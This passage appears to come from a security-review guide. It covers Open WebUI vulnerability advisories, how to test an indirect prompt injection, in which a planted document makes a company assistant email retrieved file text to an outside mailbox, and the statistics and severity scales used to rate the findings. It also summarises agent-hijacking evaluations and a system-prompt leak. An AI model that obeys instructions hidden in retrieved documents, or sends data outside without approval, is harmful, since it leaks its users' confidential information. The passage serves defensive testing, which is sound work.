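Open WebUI, the self-hosted platform whose Milvus flaw was described earlier, has an unusually large number of public security advisories. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Open-Webui package* lists 23 entries dated 2025 and more than 100 dated 2026. Many of them describe the same mistake in different parts of the application.

An administrator can restrict a model to certain users, and the main chat function checks whether the user is allowed to use it. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45365*, GitLab's *CVE-2026-44556* (2026), GitLab's *CVE-2026-44563* (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2026-44555* describe four ways to bypass that check.

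| Advisory | How a user could avoid the check | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-45365 | Adding an internal setting to the request that turned the check off | 0.8.11 |
| CVE-2026-44556 | Using another endpoint that passed requests to model providers | 0.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-44563 | Using any of four endpoints that passed requests to Ollama | 0.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-44555 | Using a custom model built on top of the restricted one | 0.9.0 |

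OSV's *CVE-2026-44554* (2026) reports that any signed-in user could overwrite someone else's document collection because one endpoint never checked who owned the collection. OSV's *CVE-2026-44564* (2026) reports that users with read-only access to a shared document could change it over the live editing connection, which checked for read permission but not write permission.

The advisories about searching documents are the closest to Finding B. GitLab's list describes five routes through which a chat could retrieve text from files and collections, three of which had no permission check. The developers added checks, but the Milvus flaw made it possible to bypass them. A later advisory reports that a built-in search tool correctly worked out which collections a user could read and sent that list to the database as a filter. Most of the databases that Open WebUI supports did not apply the filter.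 A reviewer who read only the application's code could easily have approved this design, but a test with two accounts and the real database would have exposed the problem.

These flaws recur because each endpoint has to make its own check, and developers can forget one whenever they add a feature. A reviewer who finds a missing check should list every other route to the same data and test each one. The reviewer should recommend putting the check in one place that every route must pass through.

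CVE-2025-64496 has a different cause, which is that Open WebUI trusted whatever a model server sent back. MITRE's *CVE-2025-64496* (2025) explains that users could connect Open WebUI to an outside model server, which could then send code that ran in their browsers. An attacker could use this to take over an account and, with the help of another feature, run code on the owner's server. The attack worked only if the administrator had turned on Direct Connections, which is off by default, and a user had added the attacker's server.

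Many of the 2026 entries describe old flaws, so the jump from 23 advisories to more than 100 does not show that Open WebUI became less secure. OSV's *CVE-2026-44567* (2026) appeared in May 2026 but concerns a flaw that the developers had fixed in the early version 0.1.124. The count also depends on how many people are looking for flaws and how readily the project publishes what they find. Most of the access-control flaws require an account, so the login that nearly all Open WebUI installations have keeps strangers out but does not protect one employee's files from another employee.

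It is hard for owners to keep up with security fixes. An organisation that upgraded only to version 0.9.0 still had the Milvus flaw, which version 0.9.6 fixed. In July, Aix-Marseille University (2026) circulated five more advisories for versions before 0.10.0.

### What a good entry contains

The clearest advisories help owners quickly tell whether a flaw affects them. They give the affected versions, the precondition (what must be true before an attacker can use the flaw), the root cause, the impact and the fix. The table describes three of the flaws in this form.

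| | CVE-2026-44556, Open WebUI | CVE-2025-64496, Open WebUI | CVE-2026-43631, llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | Before 0.9.0 | Before 0.6.35 | From build b7492; still present in b9445 |
| Precondition | Any approved account | Direct Connections on, and a user adds the attacker's server | Idle unloading on, and the attacker can send requests |
| Root cause | One endpoint skips the model permission check | The browser runs code from an outside model server | The server releases a model that a request is still using |
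| Impact | Use of restricted models | Account takeover, and possibly control of the server | A crash, and possibly control of the server |
| Fix | Upgrade to 0.9.0 | Upgrade to 0.6.35 | No official fix by June 2026; turn the feature off |

Version numbers need particular care because sources can disagree about which versions are affected. For CVE-2025-64496, GitLab's *CVE-2025-64496* lists versions 0.6.33 and below, while Infosecurity Magazine's *High-Severity Flaw in Open WebUI Affects AI Connections* lists 0.6.34 and older. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64496* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists "0.6.224 and prior", but that version is not in OSV's list of releases. A scanner that relied on that number would wrongly flag 0.6.35 and every later 0.6 release. To determine whether an installation is affected, the reviewer can record its version and compare it with the one that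 contains the fix.

A finding should describe the root cause specifically enough to guide a repair. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2710* (2026), a fuller version of the advisory on overwriting document collections, gives the file, the function and the line numbers. It also identifies a parallel function for YouTube videos, so a developer knows to repair both.

A finding in an organisation's own code has no public version number, so the report has to identify the build and settings in some other way. The entry for Finding B might read:

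> This flaw affects the application build and index settings listed in the annex. Anyone with a staff account can exploit it by asking an ordinary question. The indexing program discards each file's permissions, and the search function never receives the identity of the person asking. On the test copy, an account with no access to the directors' folder retrieved a line from an invented salary file stored there. The firm should keep each file's permissions with its passages and apply them on every route to the index, including any that developers add later.

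### Flaws that nobody has published

A flaw is published only after someone has looked for it, found it, reported it and had it recorded. Korczynski and Korczynski found that 12 of their 25 projects had no CVEs from the previous two years, and those 12 also showed no sign of earlier security work. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues started with 89 applications, but all 21 of their application advisories came from 10 of them. Some of the other 79 may be very secure, but the absence of advisories is not evidence that they are.

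The results of new testing are more informative than a count of past advisories. Ada Logics added fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs, to a project that had never used it. The fuzzing has since uncovered nearly 50 bugs, at least 10 of them relevant to security. An advisory count made beforehand would have included none of these bugs.

Publication can also be delayed after a flaw is found. Tokarev and Itach first reported a llama.cpp flaw in July 2025. The project closed several of their reports without a fix, and another organisation, VulnCheck, assigned CVE numbers only in May 2026. Until then, a scanner that compared installed versions with the CVE catalogue could not have warned users about the flaw.

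The number of advisories for a product can't tell a reviewer how likely it is to contain another flaw. A reviewer who has searched the databases should record which ones, on what date and for which versions. The review can then say "On 20 November 2026, OSV and GitLab listed no advisory for the installed version", which a reader can check and repeat, rather than "The software has no known vulnerabilities", which claims more than the search can support.

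## Testing a model whose answers vary, and writing up the finding

The engineering firm's reviewer knows from the code that an email could be sent out of the firm if the model followed a planted instruction (Finding C), but doesn't know whether the model would follow one. The reviewer has to test this more than once, because the same attempt can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

### Why one result proves little

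If a planted instruction works 15% of the time, a reviewer who tries it once has an 85% chance of seeing it fail. Writing "The assistant ignored the instruction" would then be true but misleading. A single success is more useful because it shows the attack is possible, but it gives little idea of whether the attack works nearly every time or once in fifty.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness from the model's answers. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), an article by a penetration tester, says that this and a fixed random seed (the number that determines the server's random choices) make tests easier to repeat, but the model can still break its rules. A model that ignores an instruction at temperature zero may obey a slightly different wording, and the live application may run at another temperature. The article describes a chatbot that passed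 tests with known jailbreak patterns but revealed its system prompt two days after launch, when a user tried a variation the tests had not included.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measures how much new wording can matter. CAISI tested an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated workplace, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for that model, developing them on some tasks and testing them on others, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The model is two years old, so neither figure applies to current models. But a low success rate with published attacks may still mean only that the attacks were unsuited to the model. CAISI reports that in a later public contest, more than 400 people made over 250,000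 attempts on 13 models and succeeded at least once against each.

Findings A and B need far fewer trials, because logins and permission checks normally behave the same way every time. One request without a password is enough to establish Finding A. For Finding B, the reviewer can query the index directly from accounts with different rights, without involving the model. The OWASP AI Exchange guide *AI security testing* counts retrieving an unauthorised passage as a failure even if the model then does not use it, because the data has already crossed the trust boundary.

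### Planning the test for Finding C

The reviewer should write down the plan before the first trial. The firm's reviewer might use this one on the test copy:

| Part of the plan | What the reviewer decides in advance |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | When a question retrieves a passage with hidden instructions, the assistant can email text from another passage to an outside address |
| Marker data | An invented project file containing a random code that appears nowhere else |
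| Planted document | An invented subcontractor's report, with instructions intended to make the assistant send the project file's text to the reviewer's outside mailbox |
| Test account | An ordinary staff account with permission to open both documents |
| Control | The same report without the instructions |
| Success rule | A message containing the code arrives in the outside mailbox |
| Trials | 20 with the instructions and 20 without, using the same question and a new conversation each time |
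| Configuration | The model files, system prompt and software versions in the annex, at the live system's temperature of 0.7 |

A text search of the mailbox will find the code, so nobody has to judge whether an answer "looks leaked". The account has permission to open both documents so that a success cannot be due to Finding B.

The planted document should enter the application as a real one would. OWASP AI Exchange advises against pasting the test text into the prompt, because that skips the indexing program and any filters. The firm's reviewer saves the document in a shared folder on the test copy, waits for the nightly indexing and confirms that the question retrieves both passages. Without that check, 20 failures could mean that the model never received the instructions.

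The reviewer also needs to check that the email tool works, so they use a different account to openly ask the assistant to send a message to the outside mailbox. If the tool is broken, every attack will fail even if the model doesn't resist it.

The success rule depends on what arrives in the mailbox because a model's output can include a claim that an email was sent when it was not. The rule also has to separate outcomes that are easy to confuse. *AI/LLM Methodologies*, the testing company Cobalt's description of its service, covers documents that influence the model's behaviour, leak data through its answers or cause it to act on an attacker's instructions. A strange answer would count as the first but would not show that anyone could steal a file.

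Suppose three of the 20 runs deliver a message with the code and two more deliver a message without it. The rule in the plan counts only the first three, so the success rate is 15%. A reviewer who chose the rule after the runs could count all five messages and report 25%.

The number of trials has to stay fixed for a similar reason. A reviewer who stops at the first success might report a rate of 33% if it comes on the third run. Trying many wordings and reporting the best one also inflates the result. If ten wordings each have a true success rate of 15%, there is about an 85% chance that at least one will succeed five or more times in 20. The reviewer can try out wordings first, but should then choose one and measure it with fresh trials.

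None of the 20 control runs sent a message, but this is only weak evidence that the planted instructions caused the three successes. If the instructions made no difference, three successes among 40 runs would all fall in the 20 runs with instructions about 12% of the time. The outside address is much stronger evidence because it appeared only in the planted instructions.

### What 20 trials can establish

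Three successes in 20 trials make a rate of 15%, but another 20 trials might produce one success or six. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson interval works reasonably well for small samples. For an observed rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

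With p = 0.15 and n = 20, this gives 0.206 ± 0.154, or about 5% to 36%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives about −1% to 31%, which includes impossible negative success rates. It does even worse when all 20 trials fail, because it then gives a range from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the attack can never work.

If an attack fails in every trial, the reviewer can calculate an upper limit on its true success rate directly. An attack that succeeds 14% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) of failing 20 times in a row, so no successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this limit. The Wilson formula gives 16% because it allows for error in both directions, so the report should name the method.

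| Result | Range for the true rate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 successes in 20 | 5% to 36% | Wilson, 95% |
| 15 successes in 100 | 9% to 23% | Wilson, 95% |
| 0 successes in 20 | Up to 14% | One-sided 95% limit |
| 0 successes in 100 | Up to 3% | One-sided 95% limit |
| 0 successes in 300 | Up to 1% | One-sided 95% limit |

More trials narrow the range, but they take time. Raising the number of trials per test from 20 to 100 would increase the earlier estimate from 600 exchanges to 3,000, and from two and a half hours to twelve and a half. Twenty trials are enough to show that Finding C is real and not a very rare event, but a reviewer who wants to show that an attack almost never works needs hundreds.

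Even an attack with a modest success rate can be likely to work if the attacker repeats it. If each try has an independent 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Since the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 36%, the chance over ten tries could be from about 40% to 99%.

In Finding C, every question that retrieves the planted passage gives the attacker another try, and the attacker has nothing more to do after sending the document. The firm's staff ask 500 questions a day, so if one in 100 retrieves the passage, the attacker gets ten tries in two days.

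### When tries are not independent

The 80% figure assumes that every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened on the others. Suppose the reviewer had instead asked 20 different questions once each, and the instructions always worked with three of them and never with the other 17. The measured rate would still be 15%, but repeating a question would not change its result. A question chosen at random from the 20 and asked ten times would therefore have a 15% chance of at least one success, not 80%.

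CAISI found a similar gap when it repeated attacks on five tasks. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt at each task and 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, success within 25 would be almost certain. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and their success rates differed widely. Those differences could explain the gap even if repeated attempts at the same task were independent. Reporting a rate for each test case is therefore better than putting an overall average into the ten-try formula.

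The way the reviewer runs the trials can also make them less independent. With a fixed seed, 20 runs may produce 20 copies of the same answer, which amount to one trial. If all the runs share one conversation, an early refusal stays in the prompt and may affect later answers. The plan avoids both problems by starting a new conversation for each run and not fixing the seed.

A real attacker can learn from failures and rewrite the document, so the ten-try figure may be too low. Attacks can also develop over a long conversation. OWASP AI Exchange warns that a safeguard that holds on the first message may fail by the tenth, and recommends testing single messages and longer exchanges separately. The finding should give the measured rate, label any figure for repeated tries as a calculation, and state the assumptions behind it.

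### Using the OWASP AI Testing Guide

OWASP (2025) published version 1 of its AI Testing Guide on 26 November 2025. The guide gives reviewers repeatable tests to start from. The OWASP repository contains 32 tests: 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for the infrastructure and 5 for the data. The closest to Finding C is AITG-APP-02, *Testing for Indirect Prompt Injection*.

According to mastepanoski's *owasp-ai-testing*, a summary written as instructions for AI agents, each test has an objective, an approach, observable signs of a problem and suggested remedies. The summary gives the total as 44 tests, but the test numbers it lists account for only 32.

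For AITG-APP-02, mastepanoski lists three signs: the model follows instructions from outside content, its behaviour changes after it reads a poisoned source, or the content causes a data leak. A reviewer has to choose which of these counts as a successful attack, because a change of tone and a stolen file are very different results. The summary gives no number of trials for this test. OWASP AI Exchange tells reviewers to run tests several times and report how often an attack worked, but it also leaves the number of runs to them.

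The guide also includes tests outside security, for bias, toxic output and whether the system can explain its answers. A security review can leave these out if the reviewer notes this in the scope statement. OWASP's project page lists no version after 1.0, which is the version Srivastava describes in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. The report should still name the version, since OWASP could renumber the tests in a later one.

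### Which component to name

The reviewer has to name the component at fault in each finding, and the owner will normally fix that component. In Finding C, the fault could lie with the model, for following the instructions, or with the application, for letting the model send the email. Security specialists have disagreed over much the same question with CVE numbers.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, published in September 2025, argues that a CVE should normally name the application or the framework that loads the model. Under CVE policy, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA regards the weights as a fixed file that turns inputs into outputs as training determined. It would consider a CVE for a model only if the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security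 guarantee, and the problem was specific enough to that model for a CVE to help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks almost no proposed case meets either condition.

NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts data from a database one bit at a time through chosen queries. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application that passed on the queries. NVIDIA makes one exception, for weights that someone deliberately poisoned during training. Such a file contains a specific, reproducible fault, so a CVE could help its users, although NVIDIA thinks checking where models come from will often be a better remedy.

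Practice has mostly been consistent with this. The CVE Board (2025), which oversees the catalogue, recorded in its October minutes that its AI working group had drafted guidance and believed most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour from its CVE policy. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists GitLab, a software development platform, as the affected product for a published prompt injection flaw. It includes GitLab's version numbers, so an owner knows what to upgrade.

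There are two reasonable objections to NVIDIA's position. First, the comparison with SQL injection makes securing the application sound easier than it is, because developers have no equivalent of parameterised queries for a language model. Second, one release of a model may follow planted instructions far more often than the next, which matters particularly to organisations that host their own models, because those that have downloaded the weaker release will keep using it until someone tells them to replace it. A public number for that release could help, even if nobody had poisoned it.

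Scanners based on CVEs will also not report model behaviour, because the catalogue leaves it out. *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, describes an early proposal by the working group to separate injections that only evade detection, which would generally get no CVE, from those that cause a conventional weakness, such as exposing personal data. Zafran advises organisations to treat AI weaknesses as real exposures whether or not they have a CVE number.

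For Finding C, the reviewer should attribute the fault to the application. The firm's private code would not normally get a CVE, but NVIDIA's reasoning still helps to show where the fault lies. Another model might follow the instructions less often, but the email tool would still send whatever it was given. The evidence should include the model's version because the 15% rate depends on it.

### The parts of a finding

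Engineers need enough detail to reproduce a weakness, and they must be able to find that detail in the report. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Stig Palmquist described open-source maintainers struggling with long AI-generated reports, and asked for the minimum detail needed to understand and reproduce a problem. Other speakers wanted evidence, tests and, where possible, a proposed fix. The firm's reviewer can put the logs of all 40 runs in an annex. The planted document is a working attack, so it should go in a separate file that only the engineers repairing the assistant can open.

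The table shows Finding C in full, with a weak version beside it. The reviewer leaves the severity open until the evidence is complete.

| Part | Finding C | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Instructions hidden in an indexed document can make the assistant email retrieved text outside the firm | Prompt injection vulnerability |
| Component | The application's email tool and the function that builds the prompt, in the build listed in the annex | The language model |
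| Boundary crossed | Text from an outside author enters the model's input, and the application then sends data to the mail provider | Not stated |
| Attacker's starting position | No account or network access. An employee must save the attacker's document in a shared folder, and someone must ask a question that retrieves it | Any hacker |
| Evidence | The reviewer ran a test based on AITG-APP-02 (OWASP AI Testing Guide, version 1) on the test copy. A planted document contained instructions intended to make the assistant send text from another, invented file to an outside mailbox. In 3 of 20 runs (15%; 95% Wilson interval 5% to 36%), a message containing the file's marker code arrived. Two more runs sent a message without the code. None of 20 control runs sent a message | We made the assistant email confidential data to an outside address |
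| Root cause | The application lets the model choose an email's recipient and text even when outsiders wrote part of the prompt. No code checks either, and no employee approves them | The model cannot recognise malicious instructions |
| Impact shown | The assistant sent text from a file the test account could open to an outside mailbox. The user had not asked for an email | An attacker can steal all of the company's data |
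| Impact inferred | The code accepts any address, so an attacker could use their own. Because of Finding B, the text could come from files the employee may not open. One email could contain only what was in the prompt: the system prompt, the current conversation and five passages | Not separated from the impact shown |
| Severity | Not yet rated | Critical |
| Fix | In the email tool's code, allow only recipients on a list the firm controls. Before sending to any other address, show an employee the address and the full text, and require approval | Tell the model to ignore instructions in documents |
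| Limits | The reviewer tested one document, one question and one account, at the start of a conversation and at one temperature. Other wordings may work more or less often. The live index holds many more files, so the same question might not retrieve the planted passage there | None stated |

The weak version exaggerates what the reviewer did. "Confidential data" suggests that a real secret left the firm, but the file was invented. Nothing in the test supports "all of the company's data". A manager who learned this later might reasonably doubt the other findings. The weak version also gives no reasons for the "Critical" rating, so nobody can check or dispute it.

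Its fix depends on which component is considered at fault. If the fault is in the model, a stricter system prompt seems sensible and might reduce the success rate from 15% to 2%. At 2%, an attacker would still have about a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries. The fix in the full version applies to the email tool, whose checks engineers can test by sending it requests without using the model.

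The weak version is also hard to reproduce because it omits the fact that most attempts failed. An engineer who followed the same steps once would have an 85% chance of seeing nothing unusual, and might close the finding as a false alarm. At a 15% success rate, an engineer would need 19 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. The reproduction instructions should give the number of runs needed.

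## Severity scales and how each rates the same finding

The firm's reviewer waited for the test results before rating Finding C and can now rate all three findings, but the ratings depend on the scale. Finding C is Medium on the most widely used scale and High on a newer one for AI agents. On Microsoft's scale, it is Important or Critical, depending on how the reviewer interprets one phrase.

### Severity, likelihood and priority

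Severity is how much harm a weakness could do and how easily an attacker could exploit it. Likelihood is the chance that someone will attack within a given period. Priority is the order in which the owner fixes weaknesses, which also depends on cost, deadlines and what other repairs are needed. Finding A has the lowest severity of the firm's three findings on the two scales that score it, but the firm can fix it by changing a setting, so it may make sense to fix it first.

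Most advisories rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) leaves out legal requirements, the number of customers affected, financial losses and damage to reputation, so owners have to weigh these themselves when they set priorities.

CVSS does include one measure of likelihood, exploit maturity. It is highest when people have reported attacks or when tools exist that make attacks easier, and lowest ("Unreported") when nobody knows of an attack or of published attack code. Without reliable information, the default is to assume the worst. The reviewer keeps that default for all three findings, since "Unreported" would lower the scores merely because nobody outside the firm has seen its private code.

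### How CVSS 4.0 works

To calculate a base score, the reviewer answers eleven questions, called base metrics. Five describe what the attack requires. The other six describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system and in any other systems affected as a result. The abbreviated answers form a vector string, which a calculator turns into a score from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical. The report should state the CVSS version because, according to NVD, version 2 had no Critical band and rated everything from 7.0 up as High.

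The score is based on how experts rank severity. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups of similar severity, asked experts to compare the groups, and fitted the resulting order to the scale. The calculator looks up the top score for a vector's group and subtracts a little if the vector is milder than the worst in that group. Experts therefore consider a weakness scoring 8 worse than one scoring 4, but not necessarily twice as harmful.

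A base score describes the weakness wherever it occurs. The owner can then adjust it for the local environment, for example if a firewall limits who can attack or the data matters less than usual. FIRST asks people to label a base score CVSS-B and one adjusted for the environment CVSS-BE, and to publish the vector string with the score.

### Scoring the three findings

| Metric | What it asks | Finding A | Finding B | Finding C |
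|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close must the attacker be? | Network | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Must the attacker get past a built-in protection? | Low | Low | Low |
| Attack requirements (AT) | Does success depend on conditions the attacker does not fully control? | None | None | Present |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None | Low | None |
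| User interaction (UI) | Must anyone other than the attacker take part? | None | None | Passive |
| Confidentiality (VC) | How much restricted information leaks? | None | High | High |
| Integrity (VI) | How much can the attacker alter? | None | None | None |
| Availability (VA) | How far can the attacker deny service? | Low | None | None |
| Other systems (SC, SI, SA) | Does the harm spread? | None | None | None |
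| Base score (CVSS-B) | | 6.9, Medium | 7.1, High | 6.0, Medium |

For Finding A, the inference server accepts connections from any address, so the base attack vector is Network. The firm's firewall blocks access from the internet, and FIRST puts such measures in the environmental metrics. In those metrics, the reviewer changes the attack vector to Adjacent, which covers attacks from the same local network, and the score falls to 5.3 (CVSS-BE). Only the assistant uses the server, so FIRST's rules treat the two as one system.

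Finding A is rated Low for availability because every request uses some of the server's capacity, but overloading the server was out of scope and the reviewer did not try it. FIRST wants analysts to count only harm they are confident an attacker could cause. If a later test showed that one machine could shut out all the staff, the availability rating would be High and the score would rise from 5.3 (Medium) to 7.1 (High).

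Exploiting Finding B requires a staff account but no help from anyone else, because the attacker asks the question directly. Although the reviewer retrieved only one line of an invented salary file, the confidentiality impact is High because the search ignores permissions on every file and an employee can keep asking. The default CVSS score treats a loss of confidentiality as catastrophic for the organisation. The firm could reasonably rate the loss as serious instead, which would lower Finding B to Medium.

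Finding C takes more judgement. FIRST uses the Local attack vector when someone tricks a user into opening a malicious document on their own machine. Here a network service processes the document, so Network fits better. Attack Complexity is Low because the assistant has no filter to evade. FIRST excludes the number of attempts from Attack Complexity, but its description of Attack Requirements covers attacks that may need several tries because the attacker doesn't control all the conditions. Finding C fits that description because it worked in 3 of 20 runs and depends on a question retrieving the right passage.

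CVSS has no metric for an attack's success rate. Finding C would score 6.0 whether the model followed the document's instructions 2% of the time or 40%, so the report has to give the rate separately.

The confidentiality rating is also open to argument. One email can carry only what is in the prompt, and the attacker does not choose the retrieved passages, which suggests Low. But FIRST allows High for a limited leak if the information does direct, serious harm, and one of those passages could come from a client's confidential specification. Even after the firm repairs Finding B, a project manager's question could retrieve such a passage. Counting the unrequested email as a small loss of integrity would leave the score at 6.0.

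The next table changes one answer for Finding C at a time.

| Change to Finding C's vector | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| As scored | 6.0 | Medium |
| User interaction: Active | 5.9 | Medium |
| User interaction: None | 8.2 | High |
| Attack requirements: None | 7.1 | High |
| Confidentiality: Low | 2.3 | Low |

A reader who sees only "6.0" cannot tell which of these choices the reviewer made. The vector string shows them:

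CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:P/VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N

The strings for Findings A and B follow the same pattern, with the values from their columns of the metrics table. Finding A's string has an extra item at the end, MAV:A, which adjusts for the firewall.

### Microsoft's classification for AI systems

Microsoft publishes a severity classification for reported flaws in its own AI systems. Staff rate each flaw Critical, Important, Moderate or Low without using a formula. They match the report to a type of flaw and its effect, and also consider how easy the flaw is to exploit.

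Microsoft rates prompt injection by what the attacker gains and whether a user has to help. An injection that steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions as that user, is Critical if it needs no user interaction (e.g. "zero click") and Important if it needs some (e.g. "one or more clicks").

Other ratings depend on how sensitive the data is. Copying a model through its answers is Critical when the weights are confidential but Low when they are public. The engineering firm runs an open-weight model, so an attacker who copied it would gain nothing they couldn't download. Reconstructing confidential training records is Important, but working out whether a particular record was in the training data is Moderate at most.

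Microsoft's AI classification covers information that an attacker infers using the model. Microsoft assesses leaks with other causes, such as a misconfigured storage account, under its ordinary definitions. Those definitions apply to Finding A, a missing login, and Finding B, a missing permission check. A reviewer who used only the AI classification would therefore leave two of the three findings unrated.

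### When a user extracts the system prompt

If an employee gets the assistant to print its system prompt, the leak is not a vulnerability under Microsoft's classification, regardless of how the employee did it. OWASP's 2026 list, however, has a category for such leaks, called Hidden Context Exposure.

Microsoft gives no reason for its rule, but OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, which the 2026 category replaced, provides a good one. It advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. If they follow that advice, leaking the prompt does no direct harm.

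The argument for a category is based on what developers put in the prompt anyway. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from a security training company, describes an attacker who steals the key to an outside service from a prompt and uses it. In another example, an attacker gets the code for a premium customer tier from the prompt and uses it to pose as a premium customer. SecureFlag blames the underlying mistakes, such as storing a key in the prompt or relying on the model to enforce access rules, and agrees with Microsoft that the prompt's wording is not the real risk.

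The two positions differ most over a leak that contains no secret but helps with a later attack. SecureFlag's example is a list of the model's tools and their parameters, which gives an attacker specific targets. At the engineering firm, someone who learned that the email tool accepts any address could plant a more effective document for Finding C. However, the fault is still that the tool accepts any address, and hiding its description would only slow the attacker down.

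The CVSS confidentiality metric depends on whether the information was restricted, so CVSS does not settle the dispute. Printing the system prompt causes no loss and scores 0.0 if the firm considers the prompt open to staff, but scores 5.3 if the firm considers it restricted. If the prompt contained the password to the mail account, the confidentiality impact would be High and the score would be 7.1.

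A reviewer should therefore read the system prompt and rate what its disclosure makes possible. Microsoft's rule makes sense for a company sorting reports about prompts it wrote itself, and it saves Microsoft from handling many harmless reports. Someone reviewing another organisation's application can't assume the prompt is harmless. If it contains a password, the finding should identify the exposed password as the problem, and the firm should change it and store the new one elsewhere, because telling the model to keep the prompt secret would leave the password in it.

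### OWASP's score for AI agents

CVSS has no metric for a program that chooses its own actions. An OWASP project has tried to add one with the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8, which appears to be the latest, came out in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

AIVSS starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift for the agent's abilities:

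uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds the ratings of ten characteristics of the agent, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.0 when defences are weak or absent, 0.83 when they are partial, and 0.67 when they are strong, meaning validated and consistently enforced by the system.

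In one of OWASP's examples, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and later uses them to perform privileged actions. The CVSS score is 8.7 and the factor sum is 8. The uplift is 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 1.01, which raises the score to 9.7. OWASP assumes no effective mitigation. Partial mitigation would reduce the score to 8.1, and strong mitigation would reduce it to 6.5.

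The reviewer might rate the ten factors for Finding C as follows.

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without approval | 1.0 | The assistant sends email without asking the employee |
| Power of its tools | 0.5 | It has one tool, though that accepts any address |
| Control by ordinary language | 1.0 | Text in the prompt can trigger the tool |
| Use of its surroundings | 0.5 | It acts on retrieved passages but has no wider data |
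| Variable behaviour | 1.0 | The attack worked in 3 of 20 identical trials |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs record what the model requested but not why |
| Memory | 1.0 | The planted document stays in the index |
| Changing identity | 0 | It always uses the same mail account |
| Work with other agents | 0 | There are none |
| Changes to itself | 0 | It cannot alter its prompt, tools or code |

The sum is 5.5 and the reviewer has demonstrated the attack, so the uplift is 4.0 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 2.1. Finding C's score rises from 6.0 to 8.1, which is High.

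Findings A and B depend much less on these abilities. In Finding A, someone who connects directly to the inference server can't reach the assistant's tools, documents or memory. The reviewer gives this finding 0.5 for opacity because direct requests bypass the application's logs, which raises the score from 5.3 to 5.5. Finding B gets 0.5 for opacity and another 0.5 because employees search in ordinary language, which raises its score from 7.1 to 7.4.

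This assumes that a factor counts only when it contributes to the flaw being scored. OWASP's examples mostly follow that approach. In one about a compromised software library, ordinary language scores 0 because it plays no part in the attack. A reviewer who instead gave every finding the assistant's full sum of 5.5 would report 7.8 for Finding A, making it High, and 8.6 for Finding B, ranking it above Finding C.

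### Whether the weights are justified

OWASP sets the threat multiplier for a demonstrated attack close to the maximum because anyone can reuse an attack written in plain language, and because AI tools can quickly turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. CAISI's tests suggest that reuse is harder than this implies, because existing attacks worked far less often than one written for the model under test. The exact multiplier makes little difference to the score, though, because raising it from 0.97 to 1.00 adds at most 0.3, and in OWASP's 8.7 example the rounded result stays at 9.7.

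The mitigation factor matters far more. Scores before mitigation cannot exceed 10, so a strongly mitigated flaw can score at most 6.7 and a partially mitigated one at most 8.3. Labelling the mitigation "strong" therefore guarantees a rating of Medium or lower, however serious the harm would be if the defence failed.

OWASP set the lower limit at 0.67 because it believes no mitigation can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. That is a reason to keep some of the uplift, but not to multiply the whole score, including the CVSS part, as the formula does. OWASP calls the CVSS score a "baseline risk floor", yet in its 8.7 example even a partial mitigation takes the result below that floor, to 8.1. A tested login would remove Finding A's weakness entirely, and a login behaves the same way every time, but AIVSS would still score the finding 3.7.

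OWASP calls 0.67 provisional. The project's contributors agreed on it and intend to adjust it when organisations report how well mitigations work. OWASP gives no separate reason for 0.83, which is roughly halfway between the other two values. These numbers are currently opinions, so a reviewer should not describe the difference between 9.7 and 6.5 as a measured reduction in risk.

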